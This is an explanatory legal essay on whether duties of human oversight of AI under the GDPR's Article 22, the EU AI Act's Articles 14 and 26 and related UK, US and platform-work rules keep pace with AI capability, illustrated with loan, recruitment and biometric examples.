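# Legal duties of human oversight and whether they scale with AI capability

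## What oversight laws require and what it would mean for them to scale

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means arrangements that let a person monitor an AI system and override, correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people made by machines without meaningful human involvement. In the long international debate on autonomous weapons, governments and campaigners argue about what "meaningful human control" over the use of force would require.

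Legislators wrote the older of these rules for narrow software, such as credit-scoring formulas. Companies now deploy general-purpose systems that draft documents, write code and operate other programs over many steps, and these systems keep getting more capable. Whether the legal duties keep up depends on what they require.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a woman's application for a €10,000 car loan. The system reads her income, expenses and credit record, estimates how likely she is to repay, and sends the refusal within seconds, without anyone at the bank looking at the file.

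Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives a bank's applicant the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The bank may still automate a refusal if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or her consent, it must give her access to a human reviewer, hear her side and let her contest the outcome. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU research project, calls for this reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds.

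A bank does not necessarily avoid this by buying the score from an outside agency. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated the agency's score as itself an automated decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes that result to the German court's factual finding that the lender relied heavily on the score and that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

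The AI Act addresses the same refusal by regulating the product. It lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except for fraud detection, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The bank is the deployer, meaning the body that uses the system under its own authority, and must assign oversight to a person and equip that person for it, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act.

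According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But nobody has to approve this woman's refusal before it is sent. The Act gives her an individual right to an explanation if she asks for one.

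The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), fits her case best. Article 18 lets her obtain an explanation of the credit assessment, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. She has these rights whenever the assessment "involves the use of" automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a clerk who glanced at the file might take her outside it but would leave her rights under the directive intact. Member states must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026 (*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48*, 2023).

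Meaningful human control, a concept from the weapons debate, does not apply to car loans, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The weapons debate is still relevant to the other two because all three must settle what a person has to know and decide before a machine's choice counts as that person's own, and the stakes are highest with weapons.

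A bank could easily satisfy one of these laws and break another. Having a risk officer who watches the refusal rate and can halt the system would do much to satisfy Article 14, but it would not satisfy Article 22, because no one considered the individual applicant's case.

### Why legislators want a person involved

The most practical reason for human oversight is that automated results can be wrong. The woman may have changed jobs last month, making her recorded income out of date, and a person who hears this can correct the result. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as the ones on accuracy and data quality. Oversight is therefore partly meant to catch problems that testing missed.

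Dignity is a different sort of reason. Many people object to having a profile settle their affairs, even when the profile is accurate. Oversight also helps with accountability, because if the refusal turns out to be unlawful discrimination, a named person with authority over the system is easier to hold to account than a supplier's software. Finally, people can contest the reasons for a decision only if someone can explain them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview makes this point in explaining why new rules were needed, noting that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, and so hard to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone.

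As systems improve, some of these reasons for oversight may weaken while others do not. The error-correction argument assumes that a reviewer catches more mistakes than she introduces. It weakens if the system becomes more accurate than its reviewers on routine cases, though it may strengthen again if the remaining mistakes are larger. The arguments from dignity and contestability do not depend on the error rate, because an applicant who is correctly refused still has nobody to talk to.

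### Approving, monitoring and deciding on use

A requirement for "a human" can mean quite different jobs. At the bank, a loan officer might read each proposed refusal and sign it before it goes out. A risk team might instead let refusals go out unsigned, but watch the overall pattern, look into anything odd and keep the power to reverse a decision or shut the system down. Or management might decide before the purchase which loans the system may handle, and leave it alone after that. Specialists often call these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

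Approval is the most expensive arrangement, and its cost grows with every application. If the system handles 2,000 applications a day and a proper review takes five minutes (both figures are illustrative), the bank needs about 167 hours of reviewing a day, or 21 full-time officers. A monitoring team of three could handle far more applications, but it would mostly see patterns and would probably miss a single wrong refusal.

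Article 14 mixes these roles. The overseer must be able to monitor and interrupt the system, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. The Act requires case-by-case approval in one area, remote biometric identification, where a system picks out people by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

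### Capability, autonomy and risk

The law distinguishes capability, autonomy and risk, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "more powerful AI". Capability is what a system can do, whether or not it is permitted to. Autonomy is how far it acts without human approval, which its deployers partly choose. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Risk therefore depends heavily on how the system is used.

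A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. Suppose a bank gives one to its staff as a chat assistant in January. A loan officer pastes in an applicant's figures, reads the reply and makes up her own mind. In June the bank connects the same model to its customer database, credit records and email, and instructs it to clear the backlog of applications. The bank now has an AI agent, which is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human intervention. The model is as capable as it was in January because nobody has retrained it. The bank has changed only what it lets the model do. Database access does let the model do more in a loose sense, but the bank can grant or withdraw access in an afternoon, and it cannot add or remove the model's skill that quickly.

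Risk does not closely track capability or autonomy. An agent that books meeting rooms unsupervised has a great deal of autonomy and is nearly harmless. The January chat assistant had almost no autonomy, but if the loan officer routinely copied its verdicts, applicants faced much the same danger as in June. Suppose the bank switches to a better model in September and keeps the same permissions. This raises capability but not autonomy. The new model probably makes fewer mistakes per application, but the bank may also be tempted to widen its permissions.

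Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it does not list capability. The Act addresses capability elsewhere, by placing extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to pose systemic risks once their training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of those models must assess and mitigate the risks, which is a different duty from putting a person in charge of each use.

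### From 1978 to the Digital Omnibus

France adopted an early rule in its data-protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing any decision that appraised human conduct on automated processing that profiled the person. Public authorities and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for such decisions. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread this weaker ban across the member states. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness. In explaining its 1992 draft, the Commission had already worried that human decision-makers might give a machine's output too much weight because it looks so objective.

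The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the rule in Article 22, extending it beyond processing that evaluates personal traits and adding an express right to human intervention. All these laws work mainly by giving rights to the person affected. The AI Act instead follows product-safety law and places duties on the provider and deployer in advance, whether or not anyone complains.

Those duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the date for most high-risk systems was to be 2 August 2026. Six days before it, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and moved the start:

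- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, credit scoring and recruitment among them
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

The legislators' reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed an August 2025 deadline.

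The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but the surrounding provisions affect how much oversight there will be. A high-risk system on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and further units of the same type and model share the exemption. A private bank that installs a scoring system in early 2027 may therefore run it for years without any Article 14 duty. If the bank later gives it a more capable model, the system probably comes under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

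The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equivalent sectoral rules may limit the Act's requirements for regulated products, including the oversight requirement. The general duty to train staff is now weaker. Firms must support AI literacy among the people who operate their systems, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The separate requirement to equip the person assigned to oversee a high-risk system still applies.

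Until December 2027, the woman who was refused a loan has to rely on the GDPR and, from late November 2026, on the consumer-credit rules.

### Reach, strictness and effectiveness

A duty can scale with AI capability in three senses, and it may scale in one but not the others. Its reach is the set of systems it covers. Its strictness is how much it demands of those systems and the people responsible for them. Its effectiveness is whether the human prevents harm in practice.

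When the bank turned its chat assistant into an agent that refuses loans, the question of reach was whether the Act now classed the system as high-risk. That depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, so even a large gain in capability need not change the classification. Reach can also shrink while systems improve. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component", the category that brings much AI in machines and devices under the Act. According to its recitals, AI intended only for user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation fulfils no safety function.

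Article 14 should require stricter oversight as the bank gives its agent more autonomy, because oversight measures must be commensurate with the level of autonomy. The September upgrade, which puts a better model in the same job with the same permissions, does not call for stricter oversight unless it also changes the risk. The GDPR has no comparable sliding scale. It treats a decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, however good the system is.

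Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, so a provider may well be in breach if no overseer can follow what its agent does. But whether oversight is effective is a question of fact that the wording of the law alone cannot settle, and a regulator would first have to discover the breach. An officer who reviews ten refusals a day can have the same title and stop button as one who clears a thousand. A more capable model may make oversight easier by giving the officer clearer reasons to check, or harder by producing work she can no longer judge.

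Each body of law also applies under its own conditions and binds its own set of people, which limits how far it could scale.

| Body of law | What triggers it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing of personal data, with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data |
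| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | A system's classification as high-risk, through its intended purpose or its role in a regulated product | Providers, who must design for oversight, and deployers, who must assign it to someone |
| Meaningful human control over weapons | The use of force with weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action | States and their armed forces, through the existing law of armed conflict; no treaty in force lays down the standard itself |

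## Solely automated decisions under the GDPR and the laws that follow or loosen it

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects for the person. A bank's refusal of a car loan within seconds, without anyone opening the applicant's file, is about the simplest case. Most disputes are harder because the company contests one of these conditions. It may argue that an outside company supplied the score, that a clerk clicked "confirm", or that the consequences were trivial.

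### What counts as a decision, and which effects are serious enough

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court of Justice interpreted the word broadly in the SCHUFA case. The applicant, OQ, was refused a loan after a poor SCHUFA score and asked the agency to disclose the data behind the score and erase some of it. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

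The judges thought the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would not have to explain it. The Court therefore treated the score itself as a decision, at least where a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

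The main guidance on how serious a decision's effects must be comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251, revised in 2018) give cancelling a contract and denying a social benefit as examples of legal effects. Similarly significant effects include losing access to credit, a job, health care or a university place. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but the guidelines allow for exceptions, such as aiming ads for high-interest loans at someone already in financial difficulty.

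The threshold for Article 22 is not very high in practice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her finances too weak. The Austrian court treated the refusal as an Article 22 matter, and the Court of Justice answered its questions on that basis.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether that wording means such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, or lawful until the person objects.

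Whether Article 22 is a right to object or a prohibition makes a large difference to a bank that automates 1,000 refusals a month. If it is only a right to object, the bank can send all 1,000 and arrange a human decision for the dozen people who object. If it is a prohibition, the bank needs an exception that covers all 1,000, whether or not the people refused know about Article 22.

Luca Tosoni (2021), in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions*, defended the narrower reading. Article 22's wording supports it, and so does its position in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object to other processing. The best argument against it is the article's structure. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person still has a right to human intervention. If the general rule were only a right to ask for a human, the exceptions would take away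 very little, because the person could ask for one anyway.

WP251 interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition. The Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA, where it described the article as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. This probably settles the question for national courts unless legislators change the wording.

### The exceptions, and the human who comes afterwards

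The prohibition does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Most commercial users would like to rely on the contract exception, but WP251 reads it narrowly: automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one vacancy may need software for the first sift. A bank with 40 car-loan applications a day would find it harder to show necessity, because one officer could review them all in under three and a half hours at five minutes each, the illustrative figure used earlier.

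A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR's recitals give the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law may cover. In SCHUFA the Court expressed serious doubts about whether the scoring provision in Germany's federal data protection statute met the conditions for such a law, and left the question to the German court. Relying on consent is also difficult, because consent must be free as well as explicit, and an applicant who cannot get a loan without agreeing to an automated decision has little choice.

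If a decision is based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must offer a human reviewer, who becomes involved only after the refusal. This review on request helps to make the decision lawful but leaves it solely automated, whereas meaningful human involvement before the decision would take it outside Article 22.

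To contest a decision, the person needs to know how the company reached it. The GDPR's access right covers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the leading case on what that phrase requires. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have altered the outcome. For the car loan, the bank might explain that it would have approved her application if her recorded income had been €300 a month higher.

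The credit agency in that case, like SCHUFA, claimed trade secrecy. The Court held that a company cannot simply refuse on that ground, but must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

Companies can avoid these duties by involving a person in the decision, but under WP251 they cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating that involvement. If an employee routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the same authority, competence and access to all the data as someone who steps in after a refusal. The company should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much the human does and at what stage.

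In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK Information Commissioner's Office says that reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation and consider other factors. It advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated.

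In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on more practical guidance, which groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. This shifts attention from the individual reviewer to her working conditions. A competent clerk with formal authority may still add nothing to the decision if the screen displays a red "REFUSE" before she has read the file, or if her employer measures her only on speed. The Dutch approach is better than WP251's list because the company controls those conditions and the clerk usually does not.

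Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, in effect dismissing them. Software had flagged suspicious patterns, and Uber maintained that specialist staff had then examined the cases. The Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Among other gaps, Uber had not established the reviewers' qualifications.

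In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the same court held that drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles were also automated decisions, so the drivers could demand information about them. It ruled eight months before the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's scores.

Uber lost because it could not prove that its staff had done more than rubber-stamp the flags, though the judges did not find that this was all they had done. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has to keep evidence of what its reviewers did, because careful review is of little help in court if it leaves no record.

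### A clerk who follows the score in 97 of 100 cases

Suppose the bank, on its lawyers' advice, now has a clerk confirm or change each proposed result. Over 100 applications, the clerk follows the score 97 times. Is the bank's refusal of the woman's application still a solely automated decision?

Neither WP251 nor the Court of Justice has set a rate of human agreement with the system above which a decision counts as solely automated. A high rate is ambiguous, because a careful clerk using a good scoring system would agree with it most of the time, and so would a clerk who accepted its scores without reading the files.

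The 97% is more useful when split by outcome. Suppose the score recommended 70 approvals and 30 refusals. If the clerk's three departures were all approvals of people the score would have refused, she overturned one proposed refusal in ten. If she instead refused three people the score favoured, she confirmed all 30 proposed refusals. The bank would report 97% in both cases, but in the second, her involvement helped no applicant with a low score.

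Several further facts would push the decision towards being solely automated:

- She sees only the score and a recommendation, without the income records, bank statements or anything the applicant wrote.
- She needs a manager's approval to depart from the score, but not to follow it.
- She clears 200 files in a day of seven and a half hours, which leaves two and a quarter minutes for each.
- Her three departures came from the software, which had flagged those files as duplicates, and not from her own reading.
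- She has had no training in what the score measures or leaves out.

The clerk most needs information beyond the score and the power to depart from it. A clerk who sees only the score has nothing to weigh it against, however long she takes, and a clerk who cannot depart from it has no influence on the result. Lack of time is more a matter of degree, since two minutes may be plenty for an applicant with no income and far too little for a self-employed one.

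Article 22 protects individuals, so strictly the question is how the clerk reviewed this refusal, not how carefully she reviews files on average. If she studied three files closely and accepted the system's result on the other 97 with little review, only those three are safely outside Article 22. If the bank's log shows that she had the woman's file open for four seconds, her care with other files does not help the bank.

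The answer may change again if the score comes from an agency. After SCHUFA, whether the agency has itself taken an automated decision depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score, and a bank that confirmed all 30 low-score refusals seems to draw on it strongly. This has an odd result when a conscientious clerk reads everything and still agrees nearly every time because the score is very accurate. Her involvement is meaningful, so the bank's refusal is not solely automated. But the bank also relies heavily on the score, so the agency may have taken an automated decision itself. On that reading, an agency that improves its score makes lenders rely on it more and becomes more likely to fall under Article 22. The Court has not yet had to decide whether careful human review by the lender would change this.

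### The Commission's rewording and the Council's response

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU data law. Its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) page describes the package as technical amendments meant to lower the cost of compliance. The bill is not yet law, and it is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

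The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a rule that companies may take them, but only under one of the existing exceptions. It also wanted to let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision just as well.

Critics focused on the change from a right to a permission. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, said the plan would allow fully automated decisions in certain circumstances, which the GDPR has so far forbidden. That overstates the change, since the GDPR already allows them under the same three exceptions, and a rule that permits something "only" under listed conditions still prohibits it otherwise. Individuals could still lose some protection, because courts have read the right broadly in their favour and might read a conditional permission for companies less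 favourably to them.

The contract change would matter more in everyday practice. The bank with 40 loan applications a day now struggles to show that automation is necessary, because one officer could handle them. Under the Commission's version, the officer's availability would be irrelevant. Automation would still have to be "necessary", but it is hard to see which loan decisions that would exclude.

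The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, resisted part of this. Its first draft, from February 2026, left out the restructuring of Article 22. The European digital rights network EDRi welcomed the omission in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text that its Presidency circulated on 21 May, opens Article 22 with the existing right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, followed by the three exceptions. It also keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

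On contracts, though, the May draft moved towards the Commission's position. Under its recital 38, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive. Under WP251, by contrast, the company should compare automation with every effective alternative, including a decision by a person. Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, but they guide interpretation, and a bank's lawyers would cite this one.

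The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, after further rounds of changes to the May text. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* traces a neighbouring provision on AI training, which the Presidency moved to a recital in May and restored to the articles in September, before a further version on 2 October. The May wording of Article 22 therefore indicates the Council's direction but doesn't prove what it finally approved. Summaries of the October position by SCL, an association for technology lawyers, and by White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, cover pseudonymised data, AI development and cookies, and neither lists a change to Article 22. That would be consistent with a text that stays close to the present law, though a summary could also leave out a change as small as the contract clarification.

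The European Parliament has not adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in late June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. The committees may still amend the report, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until Parliament settles its mandate. For now, a bank in the EU has to follow the existing Article 22, as the Court of Justice interprets it.

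### The United Kingdom drops the general prohibition

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

A company no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent to make significant automated decisions that do not involve sensitive data. It can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. But it must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The restrictions on decisions based on sensitive data remain broadly the same.

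If the woman lived in Leeds, her bank could automate the refusal without asking for her consent or showing that automation was necessary. She could still have a person review the case. The UK change removes the general prohibition but keeps the remedies for people who use them. The narrower reading of the EU's Article 22 would have had roughly the same result.

UK statute defines a solely automated decision, a matter the EU has left to guidelines. A decision qualifies if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The minister responsible can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could tighten the standard or leave it with little practical effect. For example, if a regulation treated any trained clerk's sign-off as meaningful,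 the rules would no longer cover the clerk who follows the score in 97 cases, whatever her working conditions.

### American rules and the EU's rule for platform workers

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. States and cities have regulated particular decisions, mostly in employment.

California adopted a law in September 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier attempt, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. Such a rule is much narrower than Article 22, which also covers loans, benefits and school places, but it addresses one of the most serious decisions an employer makes. It shares Article 22's weakness, because an employer can avoid it by having a manager approve the dismissal, so much depends on what the manager must do.

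California's privacy regulator had already defined human involvement in rules it completed in 2025, which businesses must follow from January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the one in WP251, but it is binding. The rules give people a right to opt out rather than prohibiting such decisions by default, and a business can generally avoid offering the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

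New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit and notice to candidates, but not a human decision-maker. The city's rules cover employers that rely on a tool's score alone, give the score more weight than any other criterion, or use it to override a human's conclusion. This test has an advantage over Article 22's because an employer cannot avoid the law merely by adding a reviewer if the score still counts for more than any other criterion.

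The EU has gone beyond Article 22 for people who work through apps. Under its Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform cannot avoid this requirement by relying on consent or contractual necessity. Uber's drivers had to argue that staff involvement was symbolic to bring their case under Article 22. Under the directive, a platform with symbolic reviewers would be in breach.

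### An agent that takes 300 steps before one refusal

Article 22 does not define AI or set any measure of how advanced a system is. A decision can be solely automated whether it comes from a points table in a spreadsheet or an agent built on the newest general-purpose model. The rule therefore still applies as technology advances, and it covers more decisions as organisations automate more of them, although agents create other problems for it.

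Suppose the bank's agent takes 300 steps on the woman's application. It sorts her bank transactions, treats regular transfers from her sister as loans, discards a blurred payslip and looks up her employer. It puts her income at €1,900 a month, though the payslip would have shown €2,400, and writes a one-page summary recommending refusal. A clerk reads the summary, finds it sensible and signs.

One could treat the refusal as the only decision and ask whether the clerk was meaningfully involved in it. Or one could extend the reasoning in SCHUFA and treat the income estimate as a decision too, since the clerk drew strongly on it. The first approach seems more likely to prevail in a case like this. The Court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision in order to close a gap in protection that arose because one company produced the score and another acted on it. Here the bank controls every step and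 owes every explanation itself. The second approach would look much stronger if the income estimate came from an outside supplier.

The clerk's involvement is then doubtful, even if she is competent, unhurried and free to disagree. WP251 calls for a reviewer who considers all the relevant data, but the agent chose which data reached her, and its summary omits the discarded payslip. Checking all 300 steps at 20 seconds each would take her 100 minutes, probably longer than assessing the application from scratch. A workable standard would fall between reading only the summary and checking every step. She should have access to the original documents and look at those that determine the outcome, in this case the income evidence. If she has only the summary, the decision looks solely automated in substance, because she has reviewed only the agent's account of the case. How well reviewers in her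 position detect mistakes is a separate, empirical question.

The explanation duty is also harder to meet. A traditional scorecard gives the same result each time, so the bank can work out exactly which change in the woman's data would have reversed it. An agent may give a different result on a second run. If the bank reruns the application with an income of €2,400 and the agent approves it in eight runs out of ten, the bank can truthfully tell her only that this income would probably have got her the loan. It is not clear that such an explanation satisfies *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

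Some agents may never reach a decision. If this one asked the woman for another document five times over six weeks, until the dealer sold the car to someone else, no single request would have significantly affected her, and nobody would have refused her anything. The Court's broad notion of a decision covers acts that affect people in many different ways, so it might cover the whole sequence. But the rulings on SCHUFA, Uber and Ola all concerned a definite score, profile or deactivation.

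Greater capability may also loosen the contract exception, even if its wording stays the same. Under WP251, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists. When software made crude errors, a human officer was clearly an effective alternative. If a system becomes faster and more accurate than the officer, the bank can argue that human decisions are no longer effective enough, especially at high volumes. A supervisory authority could reply that an effective alternative must also protect dignity and the chance to be heard, but WP251 does not state this explicitly.

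The GDPR requires "suitable" measures without tying them to a system's capability, though an authority could reasonably expect more where a system is harder to understand. Unlike the AI Act's oversight duty, Article 22 does not require that anyone be able to stop the system while it runs.

The widest gap in Article 22 is harm that does not come from a decision about a particular person. If the bank's agent misconfigures the payment system and blocks every customer's card for a day, it harms thousands of people without making a decision about any of them in the sense the article requires. A model that helps a criminal write malicious software also makes no decision about the victims. As systems become more capable, such harms make up a growing share of what they could do wrong, and a right to human review of one's own case does not protect against them.

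## Effective oversight of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Involving a person in a decision can take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, this is because human involvement does not change the purpose the provider intends the system to serve. A company that sells recruitment software is therefore still subject to Article 14 even if it promises that a recruiter will always make the final decision.

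### What the five paragraphs require

A parcel company receives 600 applications for 12 depot supervisor jobs. Software it bought ranks the applicants, and a recruiter invites the top 60 to interview and rejects the rest. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the software must comply with Article 14 once that article starts to apply.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Testing before the sale is useful, but it does not let anyone step in when the software pushes every part-time worker to the bottom of the list.

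Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to reduce the risks of both correct use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the provider could foresee the parcel company using the same ranking to choose which current staff to promote, it has to take that use into account. Paragraph 2 gives particular weight to the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements still apply in full, so a provider whose software marks down women cannot defend itself by saying that the recruiter will correct for it.

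Paragraph 3 requires measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system "when technically feasible", specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do. The European Commission reproduces five abilities, lettered as follows:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
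- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs all five in full. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the list a loose collection. A stop button is concrete, while an understanding of the system's limitations could mean many things. The paper also notes that paragraph 4 covers the system's output but not its input. This is a serious omission in recruitment, where a recruiter may know exactly what rank 412 means and still misjudge the applicant because the software misread a two-column CV and lost half the work history.

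Paragraph 4 also only requires the provider to make these abilities possible. Whether the recruiter has the time and will to use them depends on her employer.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires two people to separately check a match made by remote biometric identification, for example when stadium cameras pick a banned spectator's face out of the crowd. Both need competence, training and authority.

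Much of the protection comes from the requirement that the reviewers work "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If they judge independently, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it, the rate stays at one in ten. The actual rate will usually be somewhere in between, because two people looking at the same blurred image tend to make the same mistake.

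The possible exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum covers areas where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. It removes only the double check, so somebody must still be able to oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets further limits on police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They need authorisation from a judge or a binding administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

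Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 sets a number of people, and that number does not change as the matching software becomes more accurate.

### The provider's work and the deployer's

The provider's choices before the sale limit what the recruiter can do later. The provider might build in a view of each CV beside its rank, a control for moving an applicant up, and a switch that suspends the ranking. It might also instruct customers to have someone read a random sample of low-ranked CVs every week. The parcel company can organise the sampling, but it can hardly add a missing switch. The Act requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible", so the provider can specify a procedure for the customer in place of a control it was unable to build. This may shift work to a customer that, unlike the provider, does not understand the system.

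The deployer's main duty is in Article 26. The parcel company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor it on that basis
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
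- tell applicants that it uses the system, and tell staff and their representatives before introducing it in the workplace

If the company has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority, and suspend use of the system. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with financial-services rules on internal governance, but they must still appoint competent overseers.

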